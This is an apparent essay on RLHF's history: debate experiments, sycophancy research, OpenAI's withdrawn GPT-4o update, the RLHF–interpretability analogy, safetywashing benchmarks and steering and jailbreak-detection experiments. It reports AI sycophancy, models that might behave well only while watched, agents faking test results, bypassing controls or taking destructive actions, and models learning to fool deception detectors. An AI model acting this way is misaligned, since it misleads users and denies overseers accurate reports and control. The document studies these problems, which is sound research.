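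Results with language models have been mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker models to judge whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems correctly. The judge saw the stronger model defend its answer, either with or without a critic responding. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Nearly all the improvement came from the first critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The researchers tested only whether debate produces accurate labels and did not train a model on them.

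Neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has clearly reached products. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight methods in production. A laboratory could be doing so privately, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical, eight years after the proposal. AI-written critiques, a simpler related method, have done better. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

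### Which flaws better RLHF could fix

RLHF also gave researchers a working system whose failures they could study. Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and draw what they call a soft distinction between 13 tractable ones and 10 fundamental ones. Better RLHF could reasonably address the tractable problems. The fundamental ones may become less severe, but fully solving them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

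"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Casper et al., 2023) separates RLHF's tractable problems from its fundamental ones. The tractable problems include careless or unrepresentative labelers and unstable training. One fundamental problem is people's inability to judge difficult work. The paper cites a study in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Two other fundamental problems are that people can be misled, so a model may learn to win approval without deserving it, and that no single reward can represent people who want different things.

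Comparisons themselves lose information. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always recognises that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks B is worth nothing. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, so training favours A, even though B's average rating is 4 and A's is 1.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audits Anthropic's public preference data, which developers had used to train more than 200 models. Of 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two, only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. In the last two groups, the raters had done what Anthropic asked, but neither answer was good. Better models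 and clearer instructions would fix much of this problem.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the fundamental problems are specific to RLHF. A model trained by imitation can also fail in unfamiliar situations, and people who cannot recognise a good answer will struggle to write one. These problems are a good reason not to rely on RLHF alone, but they don't show that cheaper training would have been safer.

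### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, appears in both of Casper and colleagues' categories. Developers can choose less biased raters, but even those raters can be flattered.

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more warmly on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it than when the user gave no opinion of the same text. When the researchers challenged the assistants' answers to factual questions, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

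"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data to find out whether human feedback was to blame for sycophancy. GPT-4 described each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, and a statistical model used these to predict which answer the worker had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

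The researchers then tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts.

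Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training was partly responsible.

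Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the reward increases the problem. An ideally trained model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β the drift penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores g points more than every answer that corrects it. Then

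odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(g/β)

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, which is a lead of 0.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is also 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed with 30% of users' mistakes would now agree with 54%. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, the figure would fall to 14%. A small bias in the raters can therefore have a large effect in either direction. The bias adds few agreeing answers if the base model rarely goes along with false claims. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time.

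Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common.

The most recent evidence suggests that models would have been sycophantic even without RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models and versions saved after each stage of training. Even the base models shifted towards an answer when the prompt included someone's claim that it was correct, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's.

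The results were different when the researchers challenged a model's answer during a conversation by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. The fully trained models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. But the tendency to give in began with supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised version gave in most often and preference training reduced the tendency, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

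The models may have learned sycophancy from examples written by chatbots trained with RLHF. The main tests also used small models and multiple-choice questions. Still, a company that had relied on imitation would probably have had the same problem.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions two days later and began restoring the old version on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

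According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Because the main reward had restrained flattery and the new one probably encouraged it, the episode is evidence about what OpenAI rewarded more than about reinforcement learning itself.

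OpenAI's checks before the launch failed too. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and launched the update anyway. Casper and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2023. If developers use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the same mistake can go unnoticed in both.

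Sharma and colleagues had identified the problem in their research on RLHF 18 months earlier, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o internally. Yet its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, only after a public failure.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF made AI look safer than it is, because it removes visible bad behaviour and leaves the cause in place. Scott Alexander argued something similar on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, soon after ChatGPT came out. The safety group Redwood Research had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model. Alexander expected OpenAI to train away embarrassing replies in the same way until only a few determined people could still provoke them. He thought this could work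 for the next few products, but not for an AI whose first failure would be a disaster, or one clever enough to behave well only while watched.

Christiano agreed that RLHF can leave a model doing things that look fine but are bad, but replied that researchers can still train models without it. They can also use RLHF to create the failures they want to study, by training a model against a weak judge and having a stronger judge check the results. He also doubted that visible problems would push companies to find deeper solutions, because without RLHF they would have tried many other patches first.

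In an early case from 2017, a robot hand appeared to its human judges to be grasping an object when it wasn't. Sharma and colleagues later asked crowdworkers to choose between true and false answers without looking anything up. The workers usually chose the true answer, but less reliably when the false answers drew on harder misconceptions. These failures would have been less easy to observe in a model that was never trained for human approval.

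The GPT-4o episode partly supports the critics, because high approval ratings hid a fault from the people deciding whether to release the model. But the fault was obvious to the public within days. Alexander worried mainly about a model that conceals its intentions for much longer, which neither the sycophancy experiments nor the GPT-4o episode tested. Christiano considered it an open question whether such deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures. If it did, a model's good behaviour after RLHF would be poor evidence that it was safe.

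### Human judgement in 2026

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it scored answers on whether they were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. It did not publish how much weight each criterion carried, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the training depends on human preferences.

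How much training relies on human judgement depends on the task. Developers can check mathematics and code automatically, but not a short story or the design of an experiment. Elasky and colleagues report that training on tasks of the second kind still relies substantially on human experts, AI ratings or both. Even when AI does the rating, experts often choose the training data and write the marking criteria. Direct human comparisons have probably become a smaller part of training since 2022, but people still set many of its goals.

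Automatic checks bring back the problem of hand-written goals, since code can pass a test without doing what the programmer wanted. Among the current risks of AI-written research code, Bodkin and colleagues list models that leave work incomplete, fake test results or bypass controls. They also list destructive actions, citing Anthropic's 2026 documentation of its Mythos model, and mention recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involving unreleased models. RLHF did not necessarily cause these problems, but the training methods that grew out of it have not prevented them.

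AI is also starting to produce more than people have time to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said he barely looks at raw code any more. Debate and recursive reward modelling were meant for work too difficult for people to evaluate, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They know of no published work on scaling human oversight to such volumes.

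### Which benefits depended on an early start

Safety research benefited immediately in 2017, when the first experiments showed that learning from human judgement was practical. As Christiano pointed out, much of the earlier alignment work made sense only if such learning was impractical, so the result helped people decide what to work on next. A company could have shown the same thing, but probably much later.

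Constitutional AI also benefited from the early start. Anthropic published it in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It could do so because it already had a helpful assistant trained with RLHF and a procedure for training reward models. If RLHF had first been developed that year, Constitutional AI would probably have arrived after the first popular chatbots. The delay might have been short, though, because the method also needs language models that can recognise harmful answers. Larger models were better at this, so nobody could have used the method much earlier.

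It may also have mattered that safety researchers did the work. A company needs to fix a reward that produces gibberish in order to sell its product, but it has less reason to look for flattery, which users may enjoy. Anthropic's researchers looked anyway and published results that reflected poorly on their own company's reward model, which a purely commercial team might not have done. But researchers elsewhere could have tested finished chatbots without access to the reward model, and two of the most informative recent studies of sycophancy came from universities and a hospital.

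Most of the other benefits would have come whenever someone built good chatbots and trained them on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues studied commercial assistants, and Yao and colleagues used open models that did not exist until years after the first RLHF work. Debate gained the least from RLHF's early development. Irving and colleagues proposed it before anyone had made RLHF work well on language, and Elasky and colleagues needed the strong models of 2026 to test it, but did not need to collect their own human preference data. RLHF's early developers deserve credit for making Constitutional AI available sooner and for several years of practice with the method. Their work has not yet led to a proven way to supervise systems whose work people can't judge, which was the larger benefit they hoped for.

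## The argument from RLHF to interpretability

Critics of interpretability who point to RLHF are arguing by analogy. Written out as numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Researchers developed RLHF to reduce the risks of AI.
2. RLHF made language models more useful.
3. More useful models attracted money and rivals, which sped up AI development.
4. Interpretability also makes models more useful, or will if it succeeds.
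5. So interpretability may also attract money and rivals, and speed up AI development.

The history supports the claim about motives. Controlled comparisons show that RLHF made models more useful, though the gain over careful imitation was modest. Christiano and Habryka could not agree on how much this sped up AI. The argument depends most on the claim about interpretability, which has the least evidence.

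Investors will fund a useful product whatever its inventors intended, so the researchers' motives don't affect whether their work speeds up AI. The motives matter to the argument because, if safety-minded people sped up AI by accident once, an interpretability team can't rely on its good intentions to avoid doing it again.

The conclusion is only that interpretability may speed up AI, which is true of almost any research that teaches people how models work. A critic who thinks interpretability does net harm must also show that the harm from the speedup outweighs the safety gained.

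### Who argues this way

Hardly anyone has stated the whole argument in this form, but the pseudonymous writer plex came close in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024). Plex had been surprised that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suspected that interpretability had come to dominate alignment research for a similar reason. Looking inside a network could show AI companies where it is inefficient, so they have a commercial reason to support the work, while the researchers can believe they are saving the world. Plex advised researchers to ask who would cite their work, rather than whether they could imagine a good use for it.

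The post covers RLHF only indirectly, as part of what plex calls "obedience" research. In a footnote, plex argues that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast if it hadn't been helpful, and that getting AI to do what people want is currently the fastest way to grow the industry. But plex treats obedience and interpretability as two examples of the same commercial pressure, and does not infer the effects of one from the other. The footnote is also about helpfulness in general, which supervised fine-tuning provides too.

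Commenters questioned the rocket comparison. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to modify existing military rockets rather than the military modifying NASA's. Others thought interpretability was popular because its projects are well defined, give quick feedback, and teach skills that lead to ordinary machine learning jobs. One commenter thought that company leaders liked interpretability much more than abstract philosophy, but much less than RLHF. In a later review of the post, plex acknowledged some of these other explanations but mostly stood by the claim that interpretability could boost capabilities a lot and would not be enough to save the world.

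Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, worried about dual use more generally and did not cite RLHF as a precedent. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI. But he expected that if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first, and that the work would need to go private before then. He suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings with one another and promise not to use them to advance AI. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

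One reader replied that Soares was underestimating how much secrecy could hurt interpretability research. If the field advances through a few big insights, a small group can keep them private without losing much, but if it advances through tools, those tools need thousands of users to complain about them and fix them. This reader would accept AI being six months more advanced five years from now if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

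Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) considered the same worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Concern about H3, a language model design partly inspired by interpretability research, was one reason they wrote the post. They described three ways in which work on the mechanisms inside networks could advance capabilities. Making a network easier to understand might also make it perform better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might inspire someone else to design a better network, and they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that this had happened. A tool that shows whether a model has learned a concept could help engineers fine-tune it faster.

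They recommend showing potentially dangerous findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. In their view, basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they could lead to new designs or training methods. Probes carry less, and further examples of a known result carry very little. They also warn that a few findings will probably have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether it is safe to publish a major one. Neel Nanda, one of the interpretability researchers they consulted, thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else.

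The writers who do discuss RLHF by name draw different lessons from it. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, contrasted RLHF with interpretability in his opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan. He wrote that RLHF was already changing the world, while much mechanistic interpretability might not matter to engineers either way, so people should not ask these questions only about interpretability. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment work that improved capabilities, and gives this as a reason for capabilities researchers to take up alignment.

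*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* uses RLHF to argue against sorting research into safety and capabilities, because most practical alignment methods advance both. It criticizes RLHF for providing too little alignment for the acceleration it caused. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of lost preparation adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A method that brings powerful AI forward by four weeks must then reduce the risk by more than 0.04 points to be worth having, while the threshold for a method that brings it forward by one day is only about 0.0014 points.

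*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) argues that even this ratio depends on what else people already know, because technologies form a tree in which each discovery makes others easier to reach. On this view, knowing whether RLHF was harmful in 2022 wouldn't tell us what effect it would have if someone invented it today, let alone what effect interpretability will have.

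### The challenge to name one advance

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter said that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which are known to speed up progress in AI. Another asked for one example of a substantial advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and said that the research had so far had practically no effect on capabilities. Someone suggested Hyena, a design for handling long texts, whose developers had cited Anthropic's interpretability research.

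A citation is weak evidence that the cited research was decisive, because the developers might have found the same design without it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examined two papers of this kind and concluded that they would probably not shorten timelines much, though it treated them as a warning.

Two years later, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gave a longer list of successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a better classifier than any before it. Potts also credits interpretability, broadly defined, with better ways of representing word order, which helped language models handle very long texts. He admits that much of the analysis behind such advances was informal and unlike what specialists usually call interpretability.

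Whether anyone has met the challenge therefore depends on what counts as interpretability. If the term includes every careful study of how networks behave, interpretability has helped to build modern AI, but engineers at AI companies would have done much of that work anyway. The comparison with RLHF is about what safety researchers add, and by 2023 they had added little that anyone could identify.

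Interpretability research could influence AI development without being the decisive cause of any one advance. One commenter on plex's post argued that the work of Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had shaped how many people think about neural networks and had probably led to many better engineering decisions. Another replied that a company has less reason to pay for benefits that spread this widely. If interpretability speeds up AI mainly by educating everyone, commercial incentives explain less of its growth than plex supposed.

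The lack of major advances may also be a poor guide to the future. Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps alignment, so its harmless record may only mean that it isn't good enough yet to help either. Another researcher they consulted thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them a great deal. So someone who defends the field by pointing to its harmless record can't also claim the safety benefits of a much more successful version of it.

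One of Soares's readers gave another reason why the future might differ from the past. Most improvements to neural networks had come from trial and error. This gets harder as models become more expensive to train, so researchers may look to interpretability for ideas instead. Casper, however, noted that methods for making a network easier to understand have often made it perform worse.

### Five conditions

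The history of RLHF suggests five conditions under which its example would tell us something about another kind of safety research.

1. The research removes a commercial bottleneck. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka argued that RLHF did this. Copilot and Jasper made money without it, so any bottleneck was probably in products for the general public. Interpretability might remove a different one. Amodei writes that companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't be sure how badly it might go wrong. He adds that the law sometimes rules out a system that nobody can explain, for example in mortgage assessments.

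2. No cheap substitute exists. If careful imitation could have produced a similar chatbot, RLHF is responsible only for the difference between that chatbot and ChatGPT. Interpretability has to compete with prompting, further training and ordinary testing. Potts is an enthusiast for the field, but he wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

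3. Users notice the effect directly. Anyone who typed a question into ChatGPT could see within seconds that it gave a helpful answer, and the public's reaction got the attention of investors and rivals. A probe that detects misuse in the background could be valuable to a company, but its customers might never know it was there. Such a tool could still attract investment by cutting costs or winning contracts, but probably without setting off the same kind of race.

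4. Others would not have done it soon. Christiano thought that someone like Schulman would have developed RLHF anyway, and Habryka doubted it. The same question applies to each interpretability finding.

5. The safety gain does not depend on the same commercial use. Researchers would have learned that training on human judgements was practical even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. For that benefit, the acceleration that ChatGPT caused was an extra cost. Some interpretability tools are different. A monitor for dangerous behaviour protects the public only if companies run it on the models people use, so the commercial use that might speed up AI is also what makes people safer.

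Meeting one or two of these conditions is not enough. Research could remove a serious bottleneck and still barely affect the pace of AI if an easy substitute would have removed it the following month. The last condition affects whether people could have had the safety benefit without losing time, and has little to do with the size of the speedup.

### Behaviour and information

RLHF changes a model's behaviour, so once training is over, every user gets the more helpful model and nobody has to do anything else. Much interpretability research instead produces information, such as evidence that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. That information improves neither the product nor its safety until someone acts on it.

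*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of any technical idea depends on who receives it and what they do with it. This is especially true of information. Suppose researchers find the features that make a chatbot flatter its users. A safety team could use the finding to delay a launch, while a product team could strengthen the same features to get people to spend longer with the chatbot.

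OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, which shows that a warning may not stop a launch. Potts points out that, as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in detecting or fixing the problem. It might have provided a clearer warning, but OpenAI would still have had to give that warning more weight than its good test results. The safety benefits of interpretability, like its commercial effects, can therefore depend on someone acting on what it finds.

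The difference between interpretability and RLHF is a matter of degree. Steering changes a model's behaviour directly, and Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns in training. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that if developers train models against the tools they use to detect deception, the models may learn to pass those particular tests without becoming honest. Such training could do harm even if it did not speed up AI.

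### What one case can show

RLHF is a good counterexample to the claim that safety research is too marginal to affect the AI industry, but one case can't show how often safety research has such effects.

People cite RLHF because they already know how it turned out. Debate and recursive reward modelling came from the same small circle of researchers as RLHF, with the same motives and at about the same time, and neither has clearly reached products. Someone who used debate as the precedent would conclude that safety research has very little commercial effect. A fair estimate would need a list of safety projects drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

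It is only partly reassuring that such successes are rare, because a rare event can still matter if its effects are large. Suppose that one safety project in twenty turns out like RLHF, and that each of these brings powerful AI forward by eight weeks, the top of the range implied by Habryka's estimate. A new project would then bring it forward by 0.4 weeks on average, or about three days. If RLHF itself brought powerful AI forward by only three days, the average would be a few hours. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but the example shows how much the answer depends on how much RLHF sped up AI, which Christiano and Habryka disputed.

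The participants also disagree about whether RLHF did harm at all. Christiano still defends the work, and if he is right, the analogy supports interpretability research. Researchers developed RLHF for safety, and it made models more useful and provided components for Constitutional AI. Interpretability may also be useful, so it may lead to better safety methods too. This argument has the same form as the critics' and relies on the same single case.

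Usefulness can even help safety research, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products, as they did with RLHF. Hobbhahn and Chan consider the possibility that interpretability leads to models that are both more efficient and easier to understand, which might be better than getting the same improvement by trial and error. But they expect developers would soon modify such models in ways that made them harder to understand again.

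### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

The commenter who asked for an example of a major advance also suggested that a better way to settle such arguments would be to measure a method's effects on safety and on general capability separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for safety benchmarks, the standard tests that score models on qualities such as honesty or fairness. It examined which of these tests measure something other than how capable a model is.

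They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is the model's standardised result on one test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

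Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

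| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better at recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Repeats fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its conversation more highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyped | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Harder to trick into harmful answers | −31.4% |
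| Sycophancy | Less likely to repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also found that plausible arguments about which kinds of research are separate from capabilities did not reliably predict the measured correlations.

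The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena don't show that RLHF made any particular base model more capable, though they seem to support critics of RLHF because it also trains models to produce answers that people prefer. The correlations come from comparing different models, and a larger model with better pretraining will usually give better answers however its developers fine-tune it. In experiments that compared models before and after RLHF, it mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

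A low correlation does not show that research is commercially harmless either. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into harmful answers, so resistance to this counts as a distinct safety property under the test. A company would also want that resistance before opening a chatbot to the public. Research that improved it could therefore remove a commercial bottleneck without making models more capable, which is roughly what Habryka thought RLHF had done.

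Later studies also found that more capable models are not reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings from the public. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human rights scenarios, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model in the test but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

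Such correlations can be unreliable, however. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded sessions of AI agents were unsafe. The share of harmless sessions that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 across twenty. When the same answers were scored in a way that also gave credit for spotting unsafe sessions, the correlation was still 0.71. R-Judge's official score had a more basic flaw, because a model that called every session unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

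Safety benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with models' reasoning ability than with their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

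Ren and colleagues left out research into models' inner workings because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their figures don't directly cover interpretability. A more direct test would run one model with and without an interpretability tool and measure the change in both safety and usefulness. It should also include the simplest ordinary alternative, such as a better prompt, since a tool that only matches a prompt gives a company little it didn't already have.

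## Experiments on whether interpretability improves products

Steering is the interpretability tool that competes most directly with RLHF, because it changes how a model behaves. With steering, a company that wants its chatbot to flatter people less could find the pattern of activations associated with flattery and weaken it. It could also prompt the model not to flatter anyone, or fine-tune it on answers without flattery.

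### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on two of Google's small open models, the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an ordinary instruction. The researchers tried steering at four places in the models, using 500 concepts for each.

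A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A single zero makes the whole score zero. An answer that follows the instruction fluently but only half includes the concept scores 1.5, while one that keeps praising the bridge and ignores the question scores zero. The experiments showed why the formula needs to penalize crude steering this heavily. The more strongly the researchers steered, the worse the models followed instructions, whichever steering method they used. To avoid underrating steering because of a badly chosen strength, they tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

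| Method | How it works | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Training adjusts all the parameters (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Training adjusts a small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one pattern for both detecting and adding the concept | 0.543 |
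| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strengthens the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the pattern that a probe uses to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting, which needs no training, scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. It averaged about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, did not exceed 0.63 on either. Larger models are better at following prompts, so prompting is probably even harder for steering to beat in the models that companies sell.

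Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning. It works by editing activations, but it learns its edit from examples of the desired output, as fine-tuning does, and nobody has to understand what the edit means. Counting it as interpretability instead would put an interpretability method in second place.

The sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because an automatic system had labelled their features, and its labels tended to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark understated how well sparse autoencoders can perform. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA. In the original results, though, LoRA scored well below prompting, so even matching LoRA would leave sparse autoencoders behind prompting.

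AxBench tests something that prompting is good at, since anyone can ask a model to mention a bridge. Steering might be more useful when a user is trying to talk the model out of its instructions, or when a behaviour is hard to put into words, but the benchmark covers neither case.

### Detecting concepts and harmful requests

Reading activations worked much better than changing them. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could tell whether a text contained a concept. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

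The simple difference in means scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940, slightly better than asking a language model to look for the concept, which scored 0.929. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.695, or 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to pick the feature. But the test was fairly easy, because even a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the more practical task of detecting prompts that ask for help with something harmful, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak, meaning text designed to trick the model into complying. They trained detectors on the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked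 harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. They thought a detector that relies on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, while detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they still did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

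Part of the reason is that autoencoders lose information. A linear probe trained on rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Better autoencoders might fix that. But "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it.

The team did find one practical use for sparse autoencoders, which was exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers then cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

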